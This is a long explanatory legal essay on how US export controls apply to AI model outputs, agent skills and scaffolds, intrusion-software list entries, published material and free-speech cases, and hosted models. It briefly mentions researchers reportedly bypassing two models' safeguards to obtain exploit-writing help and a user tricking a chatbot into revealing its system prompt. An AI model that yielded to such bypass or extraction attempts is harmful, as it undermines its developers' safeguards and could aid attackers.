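None of these definitions requires a human author. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the EAR definition of technology "arguably sweeps in" the outputs of AI models. He was referring to outputs that might help someone carry out a cyberattack, in a discussion of a June 2026 government order that restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

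Khawam and Schnabel make the case at more length in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security. They argue that a missile guidance design is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document, and that both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content.

The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers, working with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department. The researchers asked plain questions about several categories of weapons and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

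The tests do not show how often this happens or how useful the answers were, since nobody built anything from them. Accuracy also matters legally. A confidently stated but wrong rule for cooling a turbine blade is not necessary for producing the blade, and it can't be responsible for performance the blade never reaches. Someone would have to check an answer's accuracy to be sure it was controlled.

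A model's answer may also repeat information that is already public, in which case the EAR generally does not cover it. Just Security's essay argues, however, that a model can combine scattered public facts into something no one has published, and that an answer to a single user is not a publication.

The theory is a weaker justification for banning a whole model. The Harvard Law Review's essay on the June order accepts that an answer is plainly released to the user who receives it. But it notes that the government's letter named the models but did not identify any outputs, or any listed items those outputs might help someone make. Answers a model might give do not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

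The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that a broad reading of the letter could affect many AI services whose foreign customers receive outputs remotely. The argument from the definition of technology supports controlling only particular answers that pass the three-question test, such as an accurate, unpublished rule for a listed turbine blade. Most answers, including most engineering advice, would fail the test.

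### Skills that agents write for themselves

The argument matters more for files that an agent saves than for a single chat reply. Suppose the engineering firm lets an agent run simulations of turbine blades overnight. The agent tries hundreds of shapes for the cooling passages, finds one that lets a blade run at 1,450 °C instead of 1,380 °C, and writes a design rule based on it into its skill. If the rule is correct and unpublished, 9E003.a.5 probably covers it as soon as the agent saves the file, even though nobody at the firm has read it yet.

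If the file is on a server in the United States and only Americans can open it, nothing has been exported yet. But many firms synchronise folders between offices, and if the skill reaches the German office in readable form, the firm has exported it. If the German engineer in Ohio opens the file, that is a deemed export.

Saying that the agent wrote the rule may not excuse the firm. Civil liability for export violations is strict, according to Just Security's essay, so the government does not have to prove intent. A criminal conviction would be much harder to obtain because, under the court's reasoning in Roth's case, prosecutors would have to prove that someone knew the export was unlawful.

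Having an expert classify every file would be impractical. According to the same essay, classifying technical information usually takes hours of expert work and depends on who will receive it, while an agent may revise a skill many times in one night. The essay recommends that AI laboratories use technology control plans, which defence contractors and universities already have. These plans include keeping logs, screening staff and restricting access to files.

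The firm could adapt this by having its turbine agent save everything it writes to a folder that is closed to foreign offices and to foreign staff without a licence. An engineer would classify a skill only when someone wanted to move it out of the folder. The firm would not need the same precautions for its contract-review agent unless that agent could read the engineering files and copy controlled rules into its notes.

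## Existing list entries for hacking tools and AI software

The US control list also contains entries for hacking tools, which may be relevant to the engineering firm's security-testing skill even though it has nothing to do with engines. These entries describe software by what it does rather than by the physical product it helps make. In January 2020, BIS added another such entry, for AI software that analyses images of the Earth.

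### Intrusion software

The entries for hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each state then puts the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools and technology for "intrusion software" to the dual-use list. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) describes the target as spyware sometimes called "state trojans".

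Software has to meet two conditions to be intrusion software, according to the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015):

- Its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer.
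- It extracts or changes data on the device, or makes a program depart from its normal course and run instructions from outside.

The definition leaves out debuggers, tools for reverse-engineering software, and programs that manage copyright or track lost devices.

The Wassenaar states did not put intrusion software itself on the list. They listed the tools that create, direct or deliver it, and the knowledge needed to develop it. In the current US list, the main entries are:

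| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment for the generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software for the same three purposes |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing items in 4A005 or 4D004 |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those items |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |

These entries do not cover intrusion software, even if it can generate or deliver other intrusion software, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. One advantage is that a traveller with an infected laptop does not need a licence for the malware on it.

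### The 2015 proposal

BIS published a draft US version on 20 May 2015. Its software entry was wider than the current one because it covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it. BIS said the entries would include penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, which companies buy to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. BIS also said technology for developing intrusion software included proprietary research on how to exploit computers.

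Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and almost the only exceptions were for exports to or for the US government. BIS would have refused licences by default for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a weakness that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Applicants would have had to submit the source code of the controlled functions on request.

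Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a French company's program and writes a demonstration that bypasses the program's protections and takes control of it. Her unpublished notes on how she built the demonstration are technology for developing intrusion software. Under the draft, she would probably have needed a licence to email the notes to the company, which needs them to fix the flaw.

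The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments on the draft. According to its later summary in *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said the entries were broader than the governments had intended and described the items inaccurately. They also said that licensing would heavily burden legitimate security work and that the control on technology could cripple research. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, wrote that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research.

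BIS tried to settle some of the doubts by publishing answers to common questions. It said, for example, that the draft did not cover antivirus software or programs that update themselves. Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* welcomed the assurance about updates but called the reasoning "dicey at best". The draft entry had no exclusion for updates, so an exporter would have had to rely on BIS's interpretation.

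### The 2017 changes and the US rule

The United States dropped the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar states in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 they published a revised text with three main changes:

- "Command and control" replaced the wording about operation and communication, so a tool that an analyst uses only to exchange data with malware should no longer be covered.
- A new note excluded "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology for developing intrusion software.
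- Another note excluded software that only provides updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them and the updated program is not itself a hacking tool.

BIS adopted this text in an interim final rule on 21 October 2021. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Texas can now send her notes to the French company without a licence.

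The rule drew only twelve comments. After receiving them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) delayed the effective date from 19 January to 7 March 2022, as it announced in *Information Security Controls* (2022). More than eight years had passed since the Wassenaar states first agreed on the control.

The exclusion for disclosure applies to technology, whoever receives it, but 4D004 has no such exclusion for software. If the researcher also sends the French company a program for generating demonstrations like hers, 4D004 may cover the program, in which case she needs a licence or a licence exception.

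### The licence exception

BIS created an exception for these items called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which exporters can use without filing any paperwork. It is unavailable for the most heavily embargoed countries, and it restricts exports to many governments and to private users in countries such as China. Suppose the engineering firm has a script that 4D004 covers. Under the 2021 rule, these are the results for several recipients:

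| Recipient and purpose | Can the firm use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Private company in Germany, to test its own systems | Yes |
| Private company in Israel, to test its own systems | Yes |
| Israeli government ministry, to test its own systems | No |
| Private software company in China, to test its own systems | No |
| The same Chinese company, to help it fix a weakness the firm has reported | Yes |
| Private bank in China, to test its own systems | Yes |
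| Chinese engineer on the firm's staff in the United States | Yes |
| Anyone the firm has reason to know will use it without the system owner's permission | No |

The bank qualifies because BIS gives favourable treatment to banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies. Where ACE is unavailable, the firm needs another exception or a licence. BIS adjusted the exception in a final rule effective on 26 May 2022. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the rule made the definition of a government user more specific.

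BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would be eligible for ACE and about 50 would need a licence application. These estimates are rough because BIS had no export data for the new entries and used general trade figures instead. It also estimated that all the extra applications under the rule would take 84 hours of paperwork a year, at a cost of $2,520. This seems to include only the half hour or so needed to complete each application, not the work of deciding which tools the entries cover.

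### The security-testing skill

Much of the firm's skill is probably outside these entries. Instructions to read a program's source code and look for common mistakes do not by themselves explain how to develop intrusion software. A script that sends a program faulty input and records whether it crashes does not deliver intrusion software, unless the input is designed to get past monitoring or protections.

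Whether the entries cover the skill may depend on how the agent confirms that an attacker could use a weakness. If the agent only has to show that the program crashes, the skill can stay outside the entries. But if it produces a working demonstration that defeats the system's protections and makes the program run instructions supplied from outside, the demonstration is intrusion software. The entries do not cover the demonstration itself, but they may cover the parts of the skill that produced it. 4D004 would cover a script specially designed to generate such demonstrations, and 4E001.c could cover the written method if it passes the general test for controlled technology. The firm therefore couldn't escape control by replacing the script with equally detailed prose, although the exclusion for disclosure applies only to the prose.

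The firm's scripts are still on the list even though it tests only systems whose owners have agreed, because 4D004 has no exclusion for authorised testing. The owner's permission matters later, as a condition of using ACE.

The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure probably does not cover the skill as a whole, because the exclusion's definition concerns a vulnerability that someone needs to fix, and the skill is a general method for finding many of them. A report that the skill produces about one customer's program fits the exclusion much better. The firm could send that report to a customer in China without a licence under 4E001, but it would need a licence to send the skill's controlled scripts if the customer wanted them for routine testing.

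ACE would normally be enough for the office in Germany. If a finished program also contains certain encryption functions, it instead falls under the encryption entries, which have their own exceptions.

### The scaffold and "specially designed"

4D004 does not cover the firm's general coding scaffold just because it starts the security skill's scripts, passes them instructions and collects their results, though this could sound like command and control. The entry covers only software "specially designed" or modified for one of its three purposes, not all software that can serve one.

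As with the turbine-blade scripts, the definition of "specially designed" catches software whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the listed function, and releases general-purpose software. It also catches software for use in or with a listed commodity, and releases software in several other situations, including these:

- It has the same function and capabilities as software already in production for use with unlisted items.
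- Its developers knew that people would use it with both listed and unlisted items.

The firm's scaffold is probably not caught in the first place, because nothing in an ordinary loop that calls a model and runs tools is peculiarly responsible for directing intrusion software. If BIS disagreed, the firm could rely on the release for general-purpose software. It might also rely on the release for mixed use, since its programmers use the same scaffold to fix bugs and write reports. The firm would again need documents from the time of development for either release.

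The words "or modified" are a greater risk. If the security team adds a component to the scaffold to direct intrusion software on a machine under test, it has modified that version for command and control. 4D004 probably covers that version, even though the original was an ordinary program. The releases are part of the definition of "specially designed", so BIS could argue that they do not protect modified software. The firm should keep the component in a separate package so that its other programmers can go on sharing the ordinary scaffold with foreign colleagues.

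### Agents that find vulnerabilities

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote these entries before companies sold AI agents that could find and exploit software flaws. Its February 2022 guidance for exporters, *‘Cybersecurity Items’ and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, discusses penetration-testing products at length.

A general AI model is hard to fit into 4D004, even if it can write intrusion software, because its developers trained it for many kinds of work. It may write good exploits largely because it is good at programming. A model or adapter trained specifically to produce intrusion software would fit much better if BIS treated it as software. BIS listed weights as technology in 2025, which would make it harder to argue that they are software.

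The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without using the hacking-tool entries. Its order cited a statutory power over emerging technologies and a rule on military-intelligence users, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and accessed capabilities that included writing working exploit code.

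Security specialists disagreed about what the researchers had done. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs (2026) that the reported bypass consisted of asking a model to read code and identify flaws, which security teams do every day. The difference between finding a flaw and writing an exploit matters under 4D004 because a tool that only finds flaws need not generate intrusion software. The order applied to each model as a whole, so it restricted both activities. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) described the order as a control on automated vulnerability discovery, and Mayer Brown warned that other cloud tools that identify vulnerabilities could be restricted in the same way.

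Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two grounds for controlling a model. A government can control it because it gives an adversary something they could not get elsewhere, or because it has a sensitive capability, whether or not others offer the same. The January 2025 entry for weights partly followed the first approach, because it excluded closed models no better than the best published one. 4D004 follows the second, so it applies to an unpublished American tool even if foreign companies sell equivalent ones. This makes the entry easier to apply, since nobody has to survey the world market, but American security companies may need licences for tools that foreign customers can buy elsewhere.

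The history since 2013 shows that an entry for agent tools based on function will cover defenders as well as attackers unless it contains exclusions, because both use much the same software and knowledge. Promises of sensible licensing are a poor substitute for exclusions. With its 2015 draft, BIS said it expected to issue broad licences, but researchers would still have had to apply for them before sharing urgent findings.

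### The 2020 control on geospatial imagery software

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took a much narrower approach. Geospatial imagery includes satellite and aerial pictures. The rule created entry 0D521 on 6 January 2020 and required a licence to export the software to any destination except Canada. The only other exception was for certain exports to the US government.

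The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used to recognise images. The network's task had to be analysing geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of data points that represent a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. Provide a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create positive and negative examples.
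2. Adjust the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation, to reduce variation between pixels.
3. Train the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

A US company that sold a program for training a network to find missile launchers in satellite pictures needed a licence to sell it in the United Kingdom if the program had all four features. The entry did not cover the program if customers marked the launchers by typing coordinates into a text file instead of using a graphical interface, or if it trained another type of network, such as a transformer, the design behind most large language models. A company could therefore have changed its product to fall outside the entry without making it less useful to an army.

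The entry probably did not cover a trained network exported on its own either, because the network is the product of the training software and has no interface for marking objects. By contrast, the 2025 entry for model weights covered the learned numbers but not the code that produced them.

A general coding scaffold would not have met the description, even if an agent could use it to write a matching program. A skill that included a complete program with all four features would have contained controlled software. On the narrow reading of "software", 0D521 would not have covered a skill that only explained in prose how to build such a program.

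BIS put the entry in a temporary class, 0Y521, for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but that no existing entry describes. An item stays in this class for a year. BIS can extend that twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international group. After three years, BIS can extend it only if the under secretary determines that this serves US national security or foreign policy interests. If the item has not moved to another entry by the time the classification expires, it becomes EAR99.

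The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar states within the first year, but the pandemic kept them from meeting formally in 2020 and limited their discussions in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the entry for the second time, until 6 January 2023. The table in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulations checked in June 2026, still gives that date and records no later amendment. The control has therefore lapsed under its own terms, although its text is still in the regulations. The same table still lists an epoxy that was due to become EAR99 in November 2016, so an exporter who finds an item there has to check the date as well as the description.

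Few companies could have fallen under 0D521 by accident, and an exporter could check a product against the four features the entry listed. But because the entry was so precise, a small design change could take a product outside the control. An entry that listed the features of today's agent scaffolds would have the same weakness, since programmers change those features often and agents can rewrite their own scaffolds.

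Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the temporary class for AI models once it has identified the technical thresholds that concern it. Exporters could then read the description and its expiry date in the regulations, whereas the Commerce Department imposed the June restrictions in a private letter to one company.

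## Published material and free speech

The engineering firm would need a licence to email its two controlled turbine-cooling rules to Germany. If it posted them on a public website, they would no longer be subject to the EAR, and the firm would not have to ask BIS before posting them. The exemption for published material is in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. It does not apply to classified information or override the State Department's separate controls on weapons data.

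### What counts as published

Technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign journal's editors or reviewers, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted.

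A skill or scaffold in an open repository normally meets this definition. Nobody then has to classify the file, and the EAR's limits on countries and recipients do not apply. But the exemption is not retroactive. If the firm emails its turbine rules to Germany on Monday and posts them publicly on Tuesday, the email was still an export without a licence.

Public skill registries and open-source scaffolds are therefore outside the EAR, so a licence requirement for skills and scaffolds would affect only the libraries that companies keep for their own staff or share privately. This may exempt fewer useful files than it seems to, since most of the public coding skills that Han and colleagues tested made no measurable difference.

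The exemption also applies to dangerous files. The firm might need a licence to send its security-testing scripts to a software company in China, but it could publish them without one for any company there to download. Once the scripts were published, a licence requirement would achieve little. Khawam (2026) makes the same point about weights in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and the January 2025 entry did not control published weights.

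### The two exceptions

Encryption software in entry 5D002 can remain subject to the EAR after publication. A compiled program is exempt only if it is publicly available and its source code meets criteria in another section of the regulations. If a scaffold encrypts its saved notes, putting the compiled program on a website may therefore not be enough to exempt it.

The other exception, which BIS added in 2020, covers software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers (the parts that hold the firing mechanism). Such software or technology stays controlled if someone posts it online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment.

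A skill that explains in prose how to make a receiver does not fit this description, because no machine tool can read it. If the skill's assets folder also contains instructions for the machine in G-code, a common format, that file does fit. If an agent reads the prose, writes the G-code itself and sends it to a printer, BIS could argue that the agent and the printer together are equipment that uses the skill to make the part. But the agent has to write a new file before the printer can work, so the prose is not ready for insertion in any ordinary sense.

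### Paid marketplaces and leaked prompts

A file can count as published even if it is sold. The current definition, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), includes subscriptions available to anyone who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information. An older version, preserved in an unofficial copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, required that any price be no higher than the cost of reproduction and distribution.

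Restrictions on sharing are a bigger problem. Suppose a marketplace sells a skill to anyone for $20 but forbids buyers to pass it on. The seller could argue that copyright also stops people from copying magazines, yet subscriptions are the section's first example. But software companies do not seem to rely on this argument. Anyone can download Microsoft's Visual Studio Code for free, but Microsoft classifies it as EAR99 and so treats it as subject to the EAR. The seller should probably do the same, unless it lets buyers share the skill. A marketplace that sells only to approved customers has an even weaker case, because the public cannot get the file.

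It is less clear whether a leaked system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot, counts as published. If a user tricks the chatbot into revealing the prompt and posts it online, the prompt is published on a literal reading of § 734.7, because everyone can read it and the section does not require the owner's consent. BIS could reply that the owner still claims the prompt as a trade secret, and that a thief should not be able to end a control by posting what they stole.

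Whether a leaked system prompt counts as published seldom matters, because few system prompts contain anything that needs a licence. It would matter if the prompt contained the turbine rules. A stranger who found the rules online and forwarded them would have a good argument that they were public. The firm could not use the leak to justify sending its whole skill to Germany, because the rest of the skill would still be private.

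The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exemption might have helped Anthropic against the June 2026 order on its models, since the exemption covers widely disseminated software. This seems doubtful for a hosted model, because even if millions of people use it, none of them receives a copy to pass on.

### The encryption cases

The same essay says the exemption reflects First Amendment values. BIS can narrow the exemption, as it did for gun files, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how far it can go.

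A court first decides whether a rule restricts speech at all. If it does, the court chooses a level of scrutiny, which is how closely it will examine the rule. A rule aimed at a particular message usually faces strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason and must use the narrowest means. A rule that has another aim and restricts speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than necessary. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require permission before someone speaks or publishes.

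In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department, which then controlled encryption software, whether its rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in it. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a defence article.

Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification itself, but not from hearing constitutional claims about it. The judge then applied intermediate scrutiny to the free speech claim and upheld the control. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the government had moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department, so no appeals court affirmed the ruling.

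Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had more success. He wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, and the State Department refused permission for both. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that licensing such speech was an unlawful prior restraint.

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one in 1999. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, and objected that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few procedural protections. It did not decide whether object code can be speech. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the case became moot before they did. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There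 Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that the opinion has been very influential despite having no legal force.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people also cannot read.

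The Sixth Circuit called for intermediate scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the harms were real and that the control would reduce them "in a direct and material way". But the Commerce Department had just amended its rules, so the judges sent the case back without applying this test. They left open whether national security justified the control and whether Junger could challenge the regulations as a whole.

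A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit also used intermediate scrutiny. It upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the code made a computer do.

### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. It first fought the State Department over export controls on such files. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the controls while the case continued, and did not decide the First Amendment question. The two sides settled, but New Jersey then made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026).

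The company challenged this law and lost in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. It rejected a comparison between code and musical scores because playing a score is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something without conveying any idea.

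Anyone challenging a rule on code in the Third Circuit must show that the rule burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. Courts are to consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it communicates.

The court dismissed the case without choosing a level of scrutiny or deciding whether design files and printer-ready files for guns are speech. The complaint listed file formats but did not explain what most of the files contained or how people used them, and the company turned down a chance to add these details.

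In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in which it had upheld New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and argued that the appeals courts now disagree. The Supreme Court has told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

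For now, free speech protection for source code depends partly on where a case is heard. A programmer in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit, can claim protection simply because the work is source code, while a programmer in New Jersey has to prove that people use the code to communicate.

### Prompts, skills and scaffolds as speech

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their work, whereas the engineering firm wants to keep its files secret and send them privately to its own offices. The First Amendment also protects speech to a single listener, but a court would probably worry less about requiring a licence to send a trade secret abroad than about a ban on publishing a paper. Roth's convictions stood even though the documents in his case included ordinary written reports, so the turbine rules would not be exempt from control just because they are in English.

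The contract-review prompt looks more like traditional speech than the firm's other files do. A lawyer could read it, disagree with it and use it without a computer. If BIS required a licence to publish it, the firm would have a strong case. The government's best reply would be Corley, in which the Second Circuit held that code a programmer uses to communicate with a computer is never protected. That might apply to sending a prompt to a model, but it applies much less well to sharing the prompt with other lawyers, who can learn from it.

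No court seems to have ruled on such a prompt. The nearest discussion is about the documents in which AI companies set out the values they want a model to have. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating what these documents say raises First Amendment problems. The argument is stronger for them than for a list of machine settings because they deal with values.

The Third Circuit drew a distinction that could help with technical skills, citing a case in which another court treated a book about mushrooms as pure expression but compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, a tool people rely on. The turbine skill's written procedure is more like the book, because an engineer can study it and learn how to design a blade. A table of several thousand settings that only an agent uses is more like the chart. Courts would probably have to examine a skill file by file,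 as a classifier does, and treat its scripts as code.

The coding-agent scaffold, at least as source code, is closest to the programs in Bernstein's and Junger's cases. If its programmers publish it so that others can study and improve it, they can point to an expressive use. The free-speech claim is much weaker for a compiled copy that a company installs for a customer.

Intermediate scrutiny could still be a serious obstacle to a control on scaffolds. The government would need evidence that the control reduces a real harm, and free scaffolds often do about as well as closed ones. A control on unpublished turbine rules would be easier to defend because a foreign team would struggle to get those rules elsewhere.

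### Weights

Whether weights are speech is less settled. Rozenshtein argues that they generally are not. Someone who knows a little Python can read the source code of a small model and see how it works, but even an expert cannot do the same with its weights. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run the model. In this respect, weights resemble object code more than the source code Bernstein wanted to publish.

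A possible objection is that weights are a kind of scientific data, like the raw output of a DNA sequencer, which nobody can read but researchers publish so that others can analyse it. Rozenshtein replies that people use weights mainly to operate a model, and only secondarily as a description of anything. This is right about most users, but less convincing for a research group that publishes a small model's weights so that others can work out what happens inside it.

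Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a model's outputs, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's aims and design its safeguards. If so, one could argue that restricting the weights restricts both the outputs and those choices.

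The partial answer in Rozenshtein's essay is that most people use models on a provider's servers and never need the weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. The answer does not help someone who can use a model only by running it on their own computer, perhaps because no company hosts it.

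### Safeguards for a licensing system

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. When officials license speech, these protections usually include clear standards for refusal, a quick decision, a burden on the government to justify refusing, and access to a judge.

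Export licensing offers much less than this. Congress has excluded most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging government agencies in court. The Commerce Department can also restrict a company by private letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

On the functional view, which Rozenshtein largely holds, weights do not need these protections. The government can require a licence to export a machine tool without giving the exporter the rights of a censored author, and on this view it can do the same for a file that makes a machine act. The Third Circuit likewise says that laws against distributing ransomware are not unconstitutional just because ransomware is code. Another objection to requiring quick decisions is practical, because nobody can recall weights once they have spread, so a rule that granted every licence application BIS failed to decide in time could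 do permanent harm.

The practical objection is a reason to design the deadline carefully. For example, a rule could require BIS to grant the licence or defend a refusal in court within 60 days. The weights would stay where they are until the judge decided. This might be slower than BIS would like for an urgent threat, but it would not release anything by default.

The functional view also makes it hard for officials to know in advance which exports involve speech. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone distributed weights mainly to express a view, such as opposition to AI regulation, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. Under the Third Circuit's test, the same file might be functional when a company copies it to its data centre in Brazil and expressive when a university publishes it with a paper for researchers to study. BIS would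 have to handle both under one rule. If that rule had no safeguards, a court that sided with the university might strike down the licensing procedure, as the Ninth Circuit panel did in Bernstein's case in an opinion that was later withdrawn.

Vagle's argument is therefore more persuasive than the functional view for a rule that covers publication, but less persuasive for one that covers only private transfers. BIS could avoid much of the problem by continuing to exempt published weights. If it ever required licences to publish skills, it would need the safeguards even more, because skills are written in readable English, which it could hardly call purely functional code.

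## Whether using a hosted model is an export

The companies that make the strongest American models mostly keep the weights private and run the models on servers, where customers send in text and get text back. An export licence requirement affects a customer in Paris only if this exchange is an export. For years BIS had said that it generally is not. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person received two of its models, and Anthropic took this to include foreign persons who only used the models on its servers.

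### What the regulations count as a transfer

Under BIS's *Part 734*, sending any file abroad is an export, but sharing one with a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export only if the file contains technology or source code. So the engineering firm could give a German engineer in Ohio a compiled copy of its blade-temperature script without making a deemed export. Her taking the copy home to Germany would be an ordinary export.

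BIS adopted the current definition of a release in a 2016 rule. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order quotes BIS's explanation that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release. Suppose all staff can open the turbine-blade folder on the firm's computer system. A German engineer who has never opened it has only potential access. Once she opens the file with the two controlled cooling rules, the firm has made a deemed export. The firm would need good access logs to prove whether she had opened the file.

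Similar controls apply in a foreign office. If the firm has a licence to send the rules to Germany, a French engineer on the permanent staff there can normally read them without another licence, because BIS exempts employees who are nationals only of certain friendly countries. For most other nationalities, the office must meet extra conditions, such as screening the employee for close ties to countries under a US arms embargo.

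Under section 734.19, the rule on passwords and other access information, a release of software includes object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out. A related provision covers people who give themselves access to the material, so a foreign employee who finds a password and uses it to read the turbine rules also needs authorisation.

Customers of a hosted model often get an API key, a string of characters that identifies them to the server. The key lets them use the model but does not give them its weights or source code, so sending it does not cause a release of either. Sending someone the password to the storage system that holds the weights could cause a release, because the recipient could use it to get the weights.

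### The cloud-computing opinions

In 2008 a company asked BIS about cloud computing, in which a provider rents out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that this service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, but it still could not knowingly help certain foreign weapons programmes.

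However, a provider that sends customers non-public software along with the service is exporting that software. Private manuals or instructions on how to access and use the service are technology subject to the EAR.

BIS could use this last point to argue that some prompts are technology. An AI company that privately emails foreign customers a guide to operating its hosted model, with prompts to copy, is doing roughly what the opinion describes. The guide would normally be EAR99, so it would rarely need a licence. The contract-review prompt is less like what the opinion describes, because it explains how to read a contract and a customer can use the model without it.

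BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page lists a January 2011 opinion on cloud computing and deemed exports, and a November 2014 opinion that is closer to the case of a hosted model. The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers customers who use an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS said that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. This was true even for foreign government users of certain encryption programs, who might have needed a licence to receive a copy.

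Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that someone using a hosted program works with it just as if it were installed on a hard drive at home. The benefit to the user is the same, but someone with a copy can also take the program apart, pass it on and keep using it after the seller objects. A provider can end a hosted user's access by closing the account.

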